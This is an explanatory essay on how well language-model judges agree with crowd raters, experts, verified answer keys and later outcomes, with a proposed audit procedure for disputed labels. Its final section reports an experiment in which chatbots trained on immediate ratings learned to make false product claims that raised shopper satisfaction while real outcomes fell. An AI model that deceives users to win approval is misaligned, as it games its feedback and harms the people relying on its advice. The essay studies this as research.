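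On the texts that divided the models, the specialists agreed with each other only 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random labeling. They agreed with crowd workers slightly more often than with each other, but there were so few texts that this difference could easily be due to chance. Expert labels therefore can't show who is right on such texts. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between people and models comes from ambiguous texts or rules rather than errors by either side.

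One study tested whether ambiguity explained the low agreement by writing a clearer codebook for a task about an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules and were relabelling texts they had already seen, which could explain some of their own improvement, but the models had no such memory. Ambiguity was therefore probably a large part of the problem in this task. It doesn't necessarily explain every item on which people and models both struggle, since they can also disagree on a hard question with one correct answer.

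### When experts side with the crowd

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected German TikTok comments from the accounts of six political parties. Raters and models answered whether each comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. Three or six crowd raters labelled each of 1,200 comments, and an independent expert then relabelled 120 of these without seeing the crowd's answers.

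The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of the 120 comments (kappa 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split. The expert agreed with the model Qwen3.5 on only 75.8% of the comments. In 26 of these 29 disagreements, the model labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert did not.

When the crowd and the model disagreed, the expert usually agreed with the crowd. The crowd majority differed from the expert on 14 comments and the model on 29. If those two sets don't overlap, the crowd and the model disagreed on 43 comments, and the expert agreed with the crowd on 29 of them, or 67%. Any overlap would raise that percentage.

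Screening and question design helped the crowd raters. The researchers recruited eight people and kept the six who passed a qualification test. An earlier group, asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, had agreed very little (0.175 on another chance-corrected measure). Splitting the question in two made people consider the topic and the attitude separately. The models also differed under the same guidelines. Qwen3.5 labelled 30.6% of the full collection of immigration-related comments anti-immigrant and GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8%, so one model's tendency to over-flag doesn't apply to every judge.

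It is also unclear how many of Qwen3.5's extra flags were mistakes. The expert's notes mention comments that favoured restricting immigration without clearly insulting immigrants, which the expert did not count as anti-immigrant. But the guidelines list demands for stricter borders as one way a comment can portray immigrants negatively, so a model that flags such a demand may have applied the written rule more literally than the expert did. Hakimi and colleagues found that every model and prompt they tried labelled comments about border control anti-immigrant more often than the crowd did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. They think the models were reacting to vocabulary, but the wording of the guidelines could produce the same result. In other notes, the expert describes clearer errors, in which the model treated vague comments as being about immigrants.

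In dietetics and mental health, GPT-4's judgments were closer to those of laypeople than to those of experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 requests for each field and generated two answers to each with different AI models. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and GPT-4 chose the better answer, and ten crowd raters per field later did the same.

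| Pairs compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and crowd raters | 80% | 80% |

Guessing between two options gives 50% agreement on average, so the judge's agreement with the experts was low. The experts' comments suggest why. One psychologist objected to an answer that told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms, and a dietitian rejected a misleading claim about carbohydrates. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the judge often overlooked such problems and treated the more detailed answer as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred a short answer that a client could follow.

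The numbers are less certain than the comments. Every agreement rate involving the judge is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if each of the 25 requests per field counted once. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed the result on one request in each field, and the gap between experts and crowd raters is four or five requests. Szymanski and colleagues report that this gap is highly significant, but with so few requests, it could still reflect which ones they happened to choose.

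GPT-4 is also an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges. Even for judges of its time, the result may depend on the prompt. Szymanski and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an expert but gave it no professional guidance, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro received several pages of guidance in the empathy study. Judges and experts had a median agreement of 83% in the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, so judges can agree with experts much more often than these rates suggest in some areas of medicine.

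### Limits of expert labels

Experts disagree because they make mistakes and because they have different priorities. Suppose every pair of answers in the dietetics and mental health study had one correct choice and the experts' errors were independent. Their agreement of 72% to 75% would then mean that each expert was right about 83% to 85% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match an individual expert only that often. But some of the disagreement was probably about what makes an answer good, in which case neither expert was wrong.

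High agreement between experts is reassuring only if they reached their views separately. The junior expert in the empathy study had trained with one of the two professors, and all three work in the same field. Some of the questions also reflect the field's conventions. Lend an Ear, for instance, measures understanding by how much the supporter paraphrased what the other person said. Experts who have learned to value paraphrasing will agree that a reply without it shows little understanding, even if the person who received the reply felt understood. Adding more experts with the same training would not correct this, just as adding more crowd raters doesn't correct a shared preference for confident answers.

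A judge can also match experts because the experts told it what to look for. In the empathy study, the judge's prompt included a warning against asking a lonely person whether there is anyone else they could talk to, because the question may push them away. One test conversation included the reply "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts called this a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings, partly because it pushed the work of support back onto that person. The model also rated it weak, while the crowd rater, who had not seen this guidance, rated it strong. The prompt also contained lines about feeling detached and giving up yoga that closely resemble one of the Lend an Ear conversations.

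The model's scores may still be right, and a developer who wants a judge to apply a professional standard should explain that standard in the prompt. But the comparison then measures how well the model follows the experts' instructions, while the crowd raters had much less guidance. A fairer test would give the model and the crowd raters the same guidance and compare them with experts who had no part in writing it. Nakamura and colleagues came closer to this by giving everyone the same codebook, but the human coders were again the authors, and they had drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models they tested.

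Experts' authority is weakest where a label depends on values. An expert on hate speech can explain what a coded phrase means to the people who use it, and a crowd rater who misses that meaning has made an error. But expertise doesn't settle the political question of whether demands for stricter borders should count as hostility. One of the psychologists preferred a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologists can study whether longer answers worry such readers, but other readers may reasonably disagree with the psychologist about how much detail to withhold from them to prevent that worry.

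## Re-examining the cases where judge and rater disagree

Many researchers send only the disputed items to a third party instead of collecting expert labels for the whole dataset. This method, called discrepant resolution, gives biased estimates of overall accuracy, but it can estimate how often the judge is right when judge and rater disagree. Published estimates range from under 30% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the disputes and who settled them.

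### Disputes about facts

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAFE, a fact-checker in which a language model splits a long answer into separate claims, runs Google searches on each one and decides whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with crowd raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims from AI-written biographies, which the raters had labelled for an earlier study. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disputed claims themselves, with full internet access, and concluded that SAFE was right about 76 of them.

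However, the raters checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. Suppose a biography correctly names someone's school, but the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it. A rater who marks the claim as unsupported has followed the instructions, yet the researchers would side with SAFE. So the 76% includes some cases where the raters had less information, as well as cases where they made a mistake.

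Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, because each of their items came with the text needed to settle it. Each item paired a source text with a statement, and the question was whether the statement was factually consistent with the source. They took 160 items from each of four existing datasets. Their judge combined GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each with four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities the models gave to each label.

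Two authors re-labelled the items on which this judge disagreed with the original label. They first worked separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed the items on which they differed. The last column is the share of items with a wrong original label divided by the share on which the judge and the original label disagreed.

| Dataset | Judge contradicts the label | Label wrong | Share of disputes in which the label was wrong |
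|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Across the four datasets, the label was wrong in about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. One of the errors in PAWS involved a sentence about a man born "with his twin Charles". The rewritten sentence referred to his "twin father", but it was originally labeled a correct paraphrase.

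The judge's confidence was a good predictor of whether the experts would prefer its label to the original. When it was only slightly more confident in its own label, the experts usually kept the original. When its confidence was above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Someone with time to review only a few disagreements should therefore start with those where the judge is most confident, but shouldn't assume that the original labels are wrong as often in the rest.

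Nahum and colleagues found a similar pattern in SummEval, a collection of summaries that both crowd workers and experts had scored from 1 to 5. They compared a judge built from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash with the crowd's median score, and counted a disagreement only if the two scores differed by more than one point. The judge was closer than the crowd to the experts' median at every level of judge confidence, and the difference grew as that confidence rose.

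The people who made the original labels in the four main datasets took reasonable care. MNBM and BEGIN each used the majority vote of three trained annotators, and both reported agreement of about 0.7 on chance-corrected measures. Some of the wrong labels may have come from a later change in the categories rather than from annotator error. BEGIN's annotators sorted replies into three groups, depending on whether the source supported them, contradicted them or did neither. A later benchmark merged the last two groups into "inconsistent", so a label could be right for the original question and wrong for the new one.

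With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. But GPT-4 had helped choose which labels the experts checked, and because there were only two possible labels, every correction changed a label to the judge's answer. Nobody re-examined the items on which the judge had agreed with the original label. A smaller model trained on the original labels fell from second to eighth of nine models after the corrections.

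### Disputes about how to read the instructions

Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, asked models whether sentences from online debates argued for a position, argued against it or contained no argument. Crowd workers had already labelled the sentences. On 200 sentences about the minimum wage, GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels 31 times and o3-mini disagreed 35 times. The researchers reviewed these disagreements but do not describe any blinding.

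GPT-4o was right in 13 of its 31 disputes (42%) and o3-mini in 10 of its 35 (29%). The human label was right in 17 of GPT-4o's disputes and 21 of o3-mini's. Because there were three possible labels, both sides could also be wrong, as they were in one dispute for GPT-4o and four for o3-mini.

In many of the disagreements where GPT-4o was judged correct, it had answered "no argument". According to Pietroń and colleagues, these sentences often sounded like arguments but did not clearly support either side outside the original discussion. Elsewhere, however, they count a similar answer as a mistake. One sentence gave the cost of closing a nuclear power plant as between $300 million and $5.6 billion. The human annotators labelled it an argument against nuclear energy, while GPT-4 sometimes answered that it only stated a fact. Pietroń and colleagues agree with the annotators because, in their view,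 the model missed the intention behind the statement. Both decisions are defensible, but a written rule for factual sentences with an obvious implication would have made it easier to tell an error from a difference in interpretation.

If disagreements resolved in the judge's favor count as correct, GPT-4o's accuracy on these sentences rises from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature, because the annotators and the model may have made the same mistake on sentences where they agreed. They suspect such cases are rare, since those sentences are probably easier, but they did not check.

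### Disputes that experts could not settle

In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025), the experts favoured neither side. Cognitive distortions are habits of biased thinking, such as assuming that someone who didn't say hello must find you annoying. The study used messages people had written to therapists, which earlier annotators had sorted into ten kinds of distortion or none. Two of those annotators had agreed on only about a third of the messages they both labelled.

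GPT-4 labelled each message five times, and the researchers kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. They then randomly drew 101 of the messages on which GPT-4 and the earlier annotators disagreed. Three people with psychology training, one of them a co-author, saw the two sets of labels in random order, without knowing which was which. They could choose either set, partly accept one, accept both or reject both.

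All three chose the model's labels about as often as the human ones. Their agreement with each other was also low (kappa = 0.20). One rejected both sets of labels for 45% of the messages, while the other two did so for 5% and 9%.

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts suggest that many messages didn't contain enough information to identify a distortion. One woman wrote that in her abusive marriage she was always told she was good for nothing. The human label was overgeneralisation, and GPT-4's labels were emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. But the passage mostly reports what other people did and said to her. A therapist would ask what she herself thought before naming a distortion.

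GPT-4's labels had agreed closely across five runs (a kappa of 0.78), yet the experts did not prefer them. Running a judge several times shows how stable its verdicts are, but the judge can make the same error every time.

### Medical answers and the problem of lenient adjudicators

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to find factual errors that people had overlooked. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers read chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, section by section. GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same answers. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately adjudicated 834 sections, and the fact-checkers also had to look for published evidence. In nearly all of these sections, the first readers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

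The published counts allow a comparison between sections that GPT-5 had flagged and those it had not.

| Sections sent for adjudication | Medical experts found an error | Fact-checkers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-5 (592) | 90% | 87% |
| Not flagged by GPT-5 (242) | 71% | 48% |

The 90% rate is weaker support for GPT-5 than it looks, because the medical experts also found errors in 71% of the sections that GPT-5 had passed. Most of those sections were included in the review because a human reader had flagged them, and the experts seldom rejected a flag from anyone. When two experts reviewed the same section, they gave the same answer 81% of the time, but that was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.05) because nearly every answer was "error". The fact-checkers provide better evidence for GPT-5, since they confirmed its flags much more often than they found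 errors in the sections it had passed.

The results also show that human labels can be a misleading standard when people overlook most errors. The first readers unanimously found an error in only six sections. Measured against the sections on which they were unanimous, GPT-5's precision was 2%, so 98% of its flags looked like false alarms. After medical experts adjudicated the disputes, its precision was 90%. An individual reader found only about 20% of the errors in the adjudicated labels, while GPT-5 found 71% of those in the medical experts' labels and 80% of those in the fact-checkers'.

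Those scores for GPT-5 are somewhat inflated, because its own flags determined which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman ran the same judge again and scored the new flags without sending them for adjudication, its precision and the share of errors it found both fell. It still found far more errors than an individual reader did.

They also tried the method on MedExpert, a collection of medical answers in which experts had marked errors. Medical adjudicators upheld 78% of the flags that GPT-5 raised on sections with no marked error. MedExpert's annotators, however, had been asked to focus on errors that could harm a patient. Some of the new errors were trivial by that standard, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus. Others could matter to a patient, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards.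 Cecil and Freedman therefore warn against treating the 78% as an audit of MedExpert's original labels.

### When two judges contradict the label

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, a leading current model, with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without an explanation. One researcher adjudicated every item in a 990-item subset on which either judge contradicted the benchmark's label, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model made a second pass, but it only flagged items for an author to decide.

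The subset included 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark that gives each question one answer labelled correct, one labelled hallucinated, and evidence for checking both. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 of them. For 24 of the 26, the adjudicator found that the evidence did not support the label.

Correcting the labels reversed the judges' ranking. JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 made 32 under the original labels, but JEV made 10 and GPT-6 made 4 under the corrected ones.

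HaluEval also has a few cases where a judge agreed with a wrong label. GPT-6 alone contradicted the label on six answers, and JEV alone on four. The adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on eight of these ten, so at least four of GPT-6's six objections were right. JEV had agreed with the wrong label on those answers, and a study with JEV as its only judge would have counted the labels as correct.

These are errors in a benchmark more than errors by raters. A language model wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, and some of the answers labelled as hallucinated mean the same as the correct one. The same paper also covers 69 disputes between GPT-6 and JEV on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The adjudicator sided with GPT-6 in 57 of them, but these were not disputes between a judge and human raters.

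### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Disputes reviewed | Who decided | Judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 100 claims from biographies | The researchers, with full internet access | 76% |
| Nahum and colleagues | About 182 items from four datasets | Two authors, who saw neither label | 46% (28% to 62% by dataset) |
| Pietroń and colleagues, GPT-4o | 31 debate sentences | The research team | 42% |
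| Pietroń and colleagues, o3-mini | 35 debate sentences | The research team | 29% |
| Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts | 101 messages to therapists | Three psychology experts, who did not know the source of each label | About half, with low agreement |
| Cecil and Freedman, MedExpert | Sections flagged only by GPT-5 | Medical experts, who also read the judge's comments | 78% |
| Li, Miao and colleagues, HaluEval | 26 answers on which both judges contradicted the label | One team member, who saw neither labels nor verdicts | 92% |

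Some of the spread is due to chance. With 31 disputes, a result of 42% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%. The difference between BEGIN (62%) and PAWS (28%) is too large for chance to explain easily.

How often a judge is right when it disagrees with raters depends as much on the quality of the human labels as on the quality of the judge. If their errors are independent, a judge that is 90% accurate is right in 69% of its disagreements with raters who are 80% accurate, as in the earlier example. With raters who are 95% accurate, the same judge is right in only 32%, because there are fewer rater errors for it to correct. This fits the results for PAWS, which had the lowest rate of wrong labels and the lowest share of disagreements in which the judge was right. An accurate judge may therefore be wrong in most of its disagreements, and a judge may be right in most of them just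 because the labels are poor.

The result also depends on which disputes are reviewed. Nahum and colleagues reviewed every dispute, regardless of the judge's confidence, and sided with the judge in just under half. The highest figure in the table comes from items on which two judges independently rejected the label, which is a much stronger sign that the label is wrong than one judge's objection. MedExpert's 78% covers only possible errors that the judge raised, and leaves out errors that the annotators marked and the judge missed.

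Finally, adjudicators need evidence they can check. They can judge a summary's accuracy against its source text, but a short message may not contain enough to identify a habit of thought. The psychology experts' low agreement is a reason to leave many of those disputes undecided rather than score the judge at 50%.

### Asking raters to reconsider

In Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while pairs of humans agreed on 81%. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

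One interpretation is that the raters had made a mistake in about a third of the disputes and recognised it when they saw GPT-4's judgment. If they had switched in all of those cases, agreement would have risen from 85% to about 90%. The results also suggest that many disputes had no single right answer. Assuming that raters who were willing to switch also found GPT-4's judgment reasonable, in another 41% of disputes the rater found it reasonable but kept a different choice.

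The 34% may also reflect persuasion. The raters read an argument for one side, written by a model that is good at sounding convincing, and received no independent evidence. Such arguments misled many readers in Wen and colleagues' study, even though those readers had the source text.

A control group would help separate correction from persuasion. Researchers could take comparisons on which GPT-4 and the rater had agreed, have GPT-4 argue for the other answer, and count how many raters switch. If 30% switched, the 34% would be very weak evidence that the raters had been wrong, but it would be much stronger evidence if only 5% switched.

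Even a bare verdict can influence the next person's judgment. Psychologists call it anchoring when an initial value pulls later estimates towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A judge's verdict is relevant to the case, so giving it some weight can be sensible, but an adjudicator who does so is no longer an independent check on the judge.

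Experts may be open to the same influence. The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study first assessed each section alone, then read comments from the human readers and GPT-5 and revised their answers. Some who had initially seen no error, or had wanted more information, marked an error after reading the comments. The comments may have alerted them to real errors, but Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could have misled them. The medical experts also agreed with more of the human readers' flags than the fact-checkers did (a precision of 87% against 75%). Perhaps the comments swayed the experts more than the fact-checkers, who were more directly asked to consult outside sources. The experts' clinical knowledge may also explain the difference.

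Discussion can also correct oversights. The two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study agreed on 76% of items before they talked and on 93% afterwards. In 69% of the changes, an expert who had judged a statement consistent with its source decided that it was not. This pattern would arise if one expert had noticed a contradiction and pointed it out to the other, who could then check it against the text. A change of mind is harder to interpret when no text or fact can settle the disagreement.

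Researchers can measure such changes only if they record independent first labels. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) reports such labels for a test of whether AI systems support social stereotypes during a conversation. Three authors labelled 125 replies from 25 conversations without seeing one another's labels, using the same guidelines as the judge. Their agreement was 0.76 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure suited to data in which one label is much more common than the other. The judge's agreement with their majority label was 0.70. If reviewers revise labels after seeing the judge's reasons, they should report the new agreement beside the original figure, because the revised labels are no longer independent of the judge.

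### An audit of disagreements

The following procedure combines the best features of these studies. It requires a judge's verdict and a human rating for each item, as in the example of an AI system answering questions about drugs.

1. **Write down the standard.** Decide what counts as the better answer before looking at the disputes, and include rules for borderline cases. Check whether the judge and the raters had the same instructions and information. If the raters had only Wikipedia and the judge could search the web, record those disputes separately instead of calling them rater errors.

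2. **Mix disputes with agreements.** Take all the disputes, or a random sample if there are too many, and add a random sample of the items on which judge and rater agreed. Shuffle them so that reviewers can't tell which are which. The agreements can reveal shared errors, and they also show whether reviewers find fault with almost everything, as the medical experts may have done.

3. **Hide the labels and the reasons.** Reviewers should see the question and the two answers in random order, but not who preferred which or why. At least two reviewers should work separately, with training that suits the items, such as pharmacists for questions about doses. The people who built the judge should not be among them.

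4. **Use independent evidence.** For a disputed dose, reviewers should consult an official prescribing guide and record the passage that settles the question. Another language model's opinion is a poor substitute, since it may share the judge's mistakes.

5. **Allow more than two verdicts.** Reviewers need to be able to answer "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "not enough information". Otherwise, disputes in which nobody is wrong will count as errors.

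6. **Save the first verdicts, then discuss.** Reviewers who disagree can compare their evidence. If they also look at the original reasons, they should see the case for both answers, in a similar length and style. For each change of verdict, they should note the fact that prompted it. A dispute that remains after discussion should stay unresolved.

7. **Report every category.** Suppose the reviewers examine 120 disputes about drug answers. They side with the judge on 54 and with the raters on 30, find both answers acceptable in 24 and cannot decide 12. The judge was right in 45% of all the disputes, or 64% of those with a winner, and a report should give both figures. If the reviewers also find that judge and rater were both wrong on 6 of 100 sampled agreements, the same report should include those 6, since they are errors by the judge as well as by the raters.

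## Judges tested against verified answers and later outcomes

Reviewers can settle a dispute about a drug dose by looking it up, but some items need no reviewer because a program or a later event shows which answer was right. An answer key contains the correct answer to a question, and a program compares it with the final answer in a response. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. An observed consequence is something that happens after a person or an AI system acts, such as a change to the wrong booking in an airline's database.

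To test a judge with an answer key or unit tests, a researcher checks two answers to the same question, keeps the pair if only one passes, and asks the judge to choose between them. A confident tone can sway human raters, but it doesn't affect labels produced this way.

These labels can still be wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 of the 40 reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were incorrect or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. GPT-4 wrote these reference answers and was also the main judge in Zheng and colleagues' study, so the judge could repeat mistakes in the reference answers.

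Automatic checks have other weaknesses. A checker that accepts only one answer format can reject a correct solution that uses another. Unit tests cover only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass every test, as one did for a student in Wen and colleagues' study. An answer key usually covers only the final answer, which a response can reach through bad reasoning or a lucky guess.

### Judging questions the model cannot answer

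Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a model can grade answers to a question it gets wrong itself. They collected 1,200 responses from six AI models to 200 questions. Forty were the MT-Bench questions, with corrected references, and 160 were new questions about business and finance, which took experts about an hour each to write. Three analysts with finance degrees, who could see the reference answer, marked each response as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

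Five of the models then acted as judges. In one version of the task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, in both orders, and chose the more correct one. The table shows the kappa between the gold labels and the choices of the two strongest judges.

| Judge | Reference answer in the prompt | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions the judge had answered incorrectly |
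|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own answer | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Written by a person | 0.91 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o had an overall kappa of 0.64 when it used its own answer as the reference, but it graded poorly on the questions it could not answer. Zheng and colleagues had reduced GPT-4's grading failures by showing it its own solution, but this only helps when the solution is right.

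The researchers also gave judges deliberately wrong references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges reached a kappa of 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so a reference's correctness seems to matter more than whether a person wrote it. Wrong references mostly led judges to reject correct responses, although judges occasionally identified a reference as wrong and disregarded it.

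Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with good references can do better than a strong judge without them. This was true when judges graded one response at a time. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. But when judges compared two responses, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

All of these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current judges fail. But the result suggests a useful check when a judge disagrees with raters. In the drug example, the judge's preference for the hedged answer is stronger evidence if the same model gives the correct dose when asked without seeing either answer.

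### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test for language-model judges, from GPT-4o's responses to difficult questions in existing collections. They sampled several responses to each question and checked them automatically. They kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses, and paired one of each. Because the same model wrote both responses, a difference in style was less likely to reveal which one was correct. The test has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

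The automatic checker sometimes rejected correct solutions because of their formatting, so Tan and colleagues had a second model check the solutions too and dropped any on which the two disagreed. This removed correct solutions that the checker rejected and the second model accepted, but a solution that both misjudged would have stayed in.

Each judge compares every pair in both orders and gets no credit if its choice changes. Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a guessing baseline of 50%, but a judge that chose at random each time would pick the right response in both orders only 25% of the time. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

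Overall, models judged the pairs about as accurately as they solved the questions, even though they had the correct answer in front of them when judging. GPT-4o did better as a judge than as a solver in mathematics (75% against 59%) and worse in coding (60% against 74%).

Scores have since risen a lot. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench, which corresponds to about 94% accuracy if the correct response appears in each position half the time. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives two scores for each judge. The first is 93.5 for Kimi-K3, 90.9 for Qwen 3.6-27B and 71.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi-K3's second score is only 80.5, so a judge's result can vary a lot within one study. Even fast judges similar to JEV, which give a verdict without an explanation, scored 81.1% to 84.6% in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026).

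*Reliability without Validity* also tested the same judges on MT-Bench, where the standard is human votes:

| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench (verified answers) | Kappa on MT-Bench (human votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.489 |

The newer Gemini model was far better at recognising correct answers but only slightly better at matching raters' votes. A researcher who had only the votes would have missed most of the improvement. Many MT-Bench questions have no single right answer, so differences in taste probably explain much of the gap. Rater errors may also explain some of it, but these figures cannot show how much.

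The high scores also call for caution because newer models may have seen the questions during training and may easily spot a 2024 model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues argue that people who rate difficult answers may favour longer or more plausible ones, but they did not have people judge the 350 pairs. JudgeBench therefore measures how often judges are right but doesn't show whether crowd raters would do worse.

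### Weaknesses that judges share with raters

A judge can do well on JudgeBench and still be vulnerable to length, tone or flattery, because its design keeps differences in style small. Krumdick and colleagues cite several studies in which length and tone strongly influenced judges, and one which concluded that judges give style too much weight and correctness too little. Crowd raters have similar weaknesses, but studies that test people and models on different items cannot show whether both make the same mistakes on the same answers.

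Sharma and colleagues came closer to showing a shared weakness, because their crowd raters and their preference model both had trouble with the same set of misconceptions. The evidence would be stronger if the study showed how often the raters and the model chose the same false paragraph.

RM-Bench, one of the test sets that *To Jev or Not to Jev* describes, is useful for studying style because it sorts pairs of answers by whether the correct one is more elaborate than the wrong one, equally elaborate or less elaborate. A researcher could give all three kinds of pair to crowd raters and language-model judges. If both groups were less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate, and they failed on the same pairs, that would be good evidence of shared error.

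An agreement test would count such failures as successes, and adding more judges does not reliably expose them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with preferred answers. The average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies. Six such judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five smaller open models, whose errors correlated little with those of the leading models (0.07), raised this to the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges.

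Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels, however. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer counts as mistaken on that item, so accurate judges will seem to share errors. In the RewardBench results, the more accurate group of judges did have more strongly correlated errors, but shared weaknesses among the leading models would produce the same pattern.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined the scores of four judges by taking the lower of the two middle scores. On 84 items where a judge had disagreed with the human ratings with high confidence, the combined score never matched the human ratings. Because the paper used those ratings as the standard, it also leaves open whether the judges or the raters were wrong, which verified answers to the same items would show.

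### Ratings given after the consequences

An answer key can't be used to judge advice whose quality depends on what happens to the person who takes it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated result before giving their ratings.

They point out that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can distort that prediction. In their example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The researchers scored a purchase as −1 if the product failed the shopper's requirement. If it met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable television scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0.

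Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true. If it would be the cheapest suitable model, the shopper expects a score of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The purchase is actually worth −1. A more convincing lie raises the expected score without changing the real one, so immediate ratings reward the lie. If the rater learns that the television isn't 8K before rating, the lie no longer raises the score.

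Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise shoppers, using a table of product features that the shoppers could not see. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the shopper, chose whether to buy, and said which of two chatbots had served it better. In one condition it gave this feedback immediately, and in the other it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out. With immediate feedback, the simulated shopper's satisfaction rose during training while the real value of its purchases fell below zero, whereas both rose when it gave feedback with hindsight.

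The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

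| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

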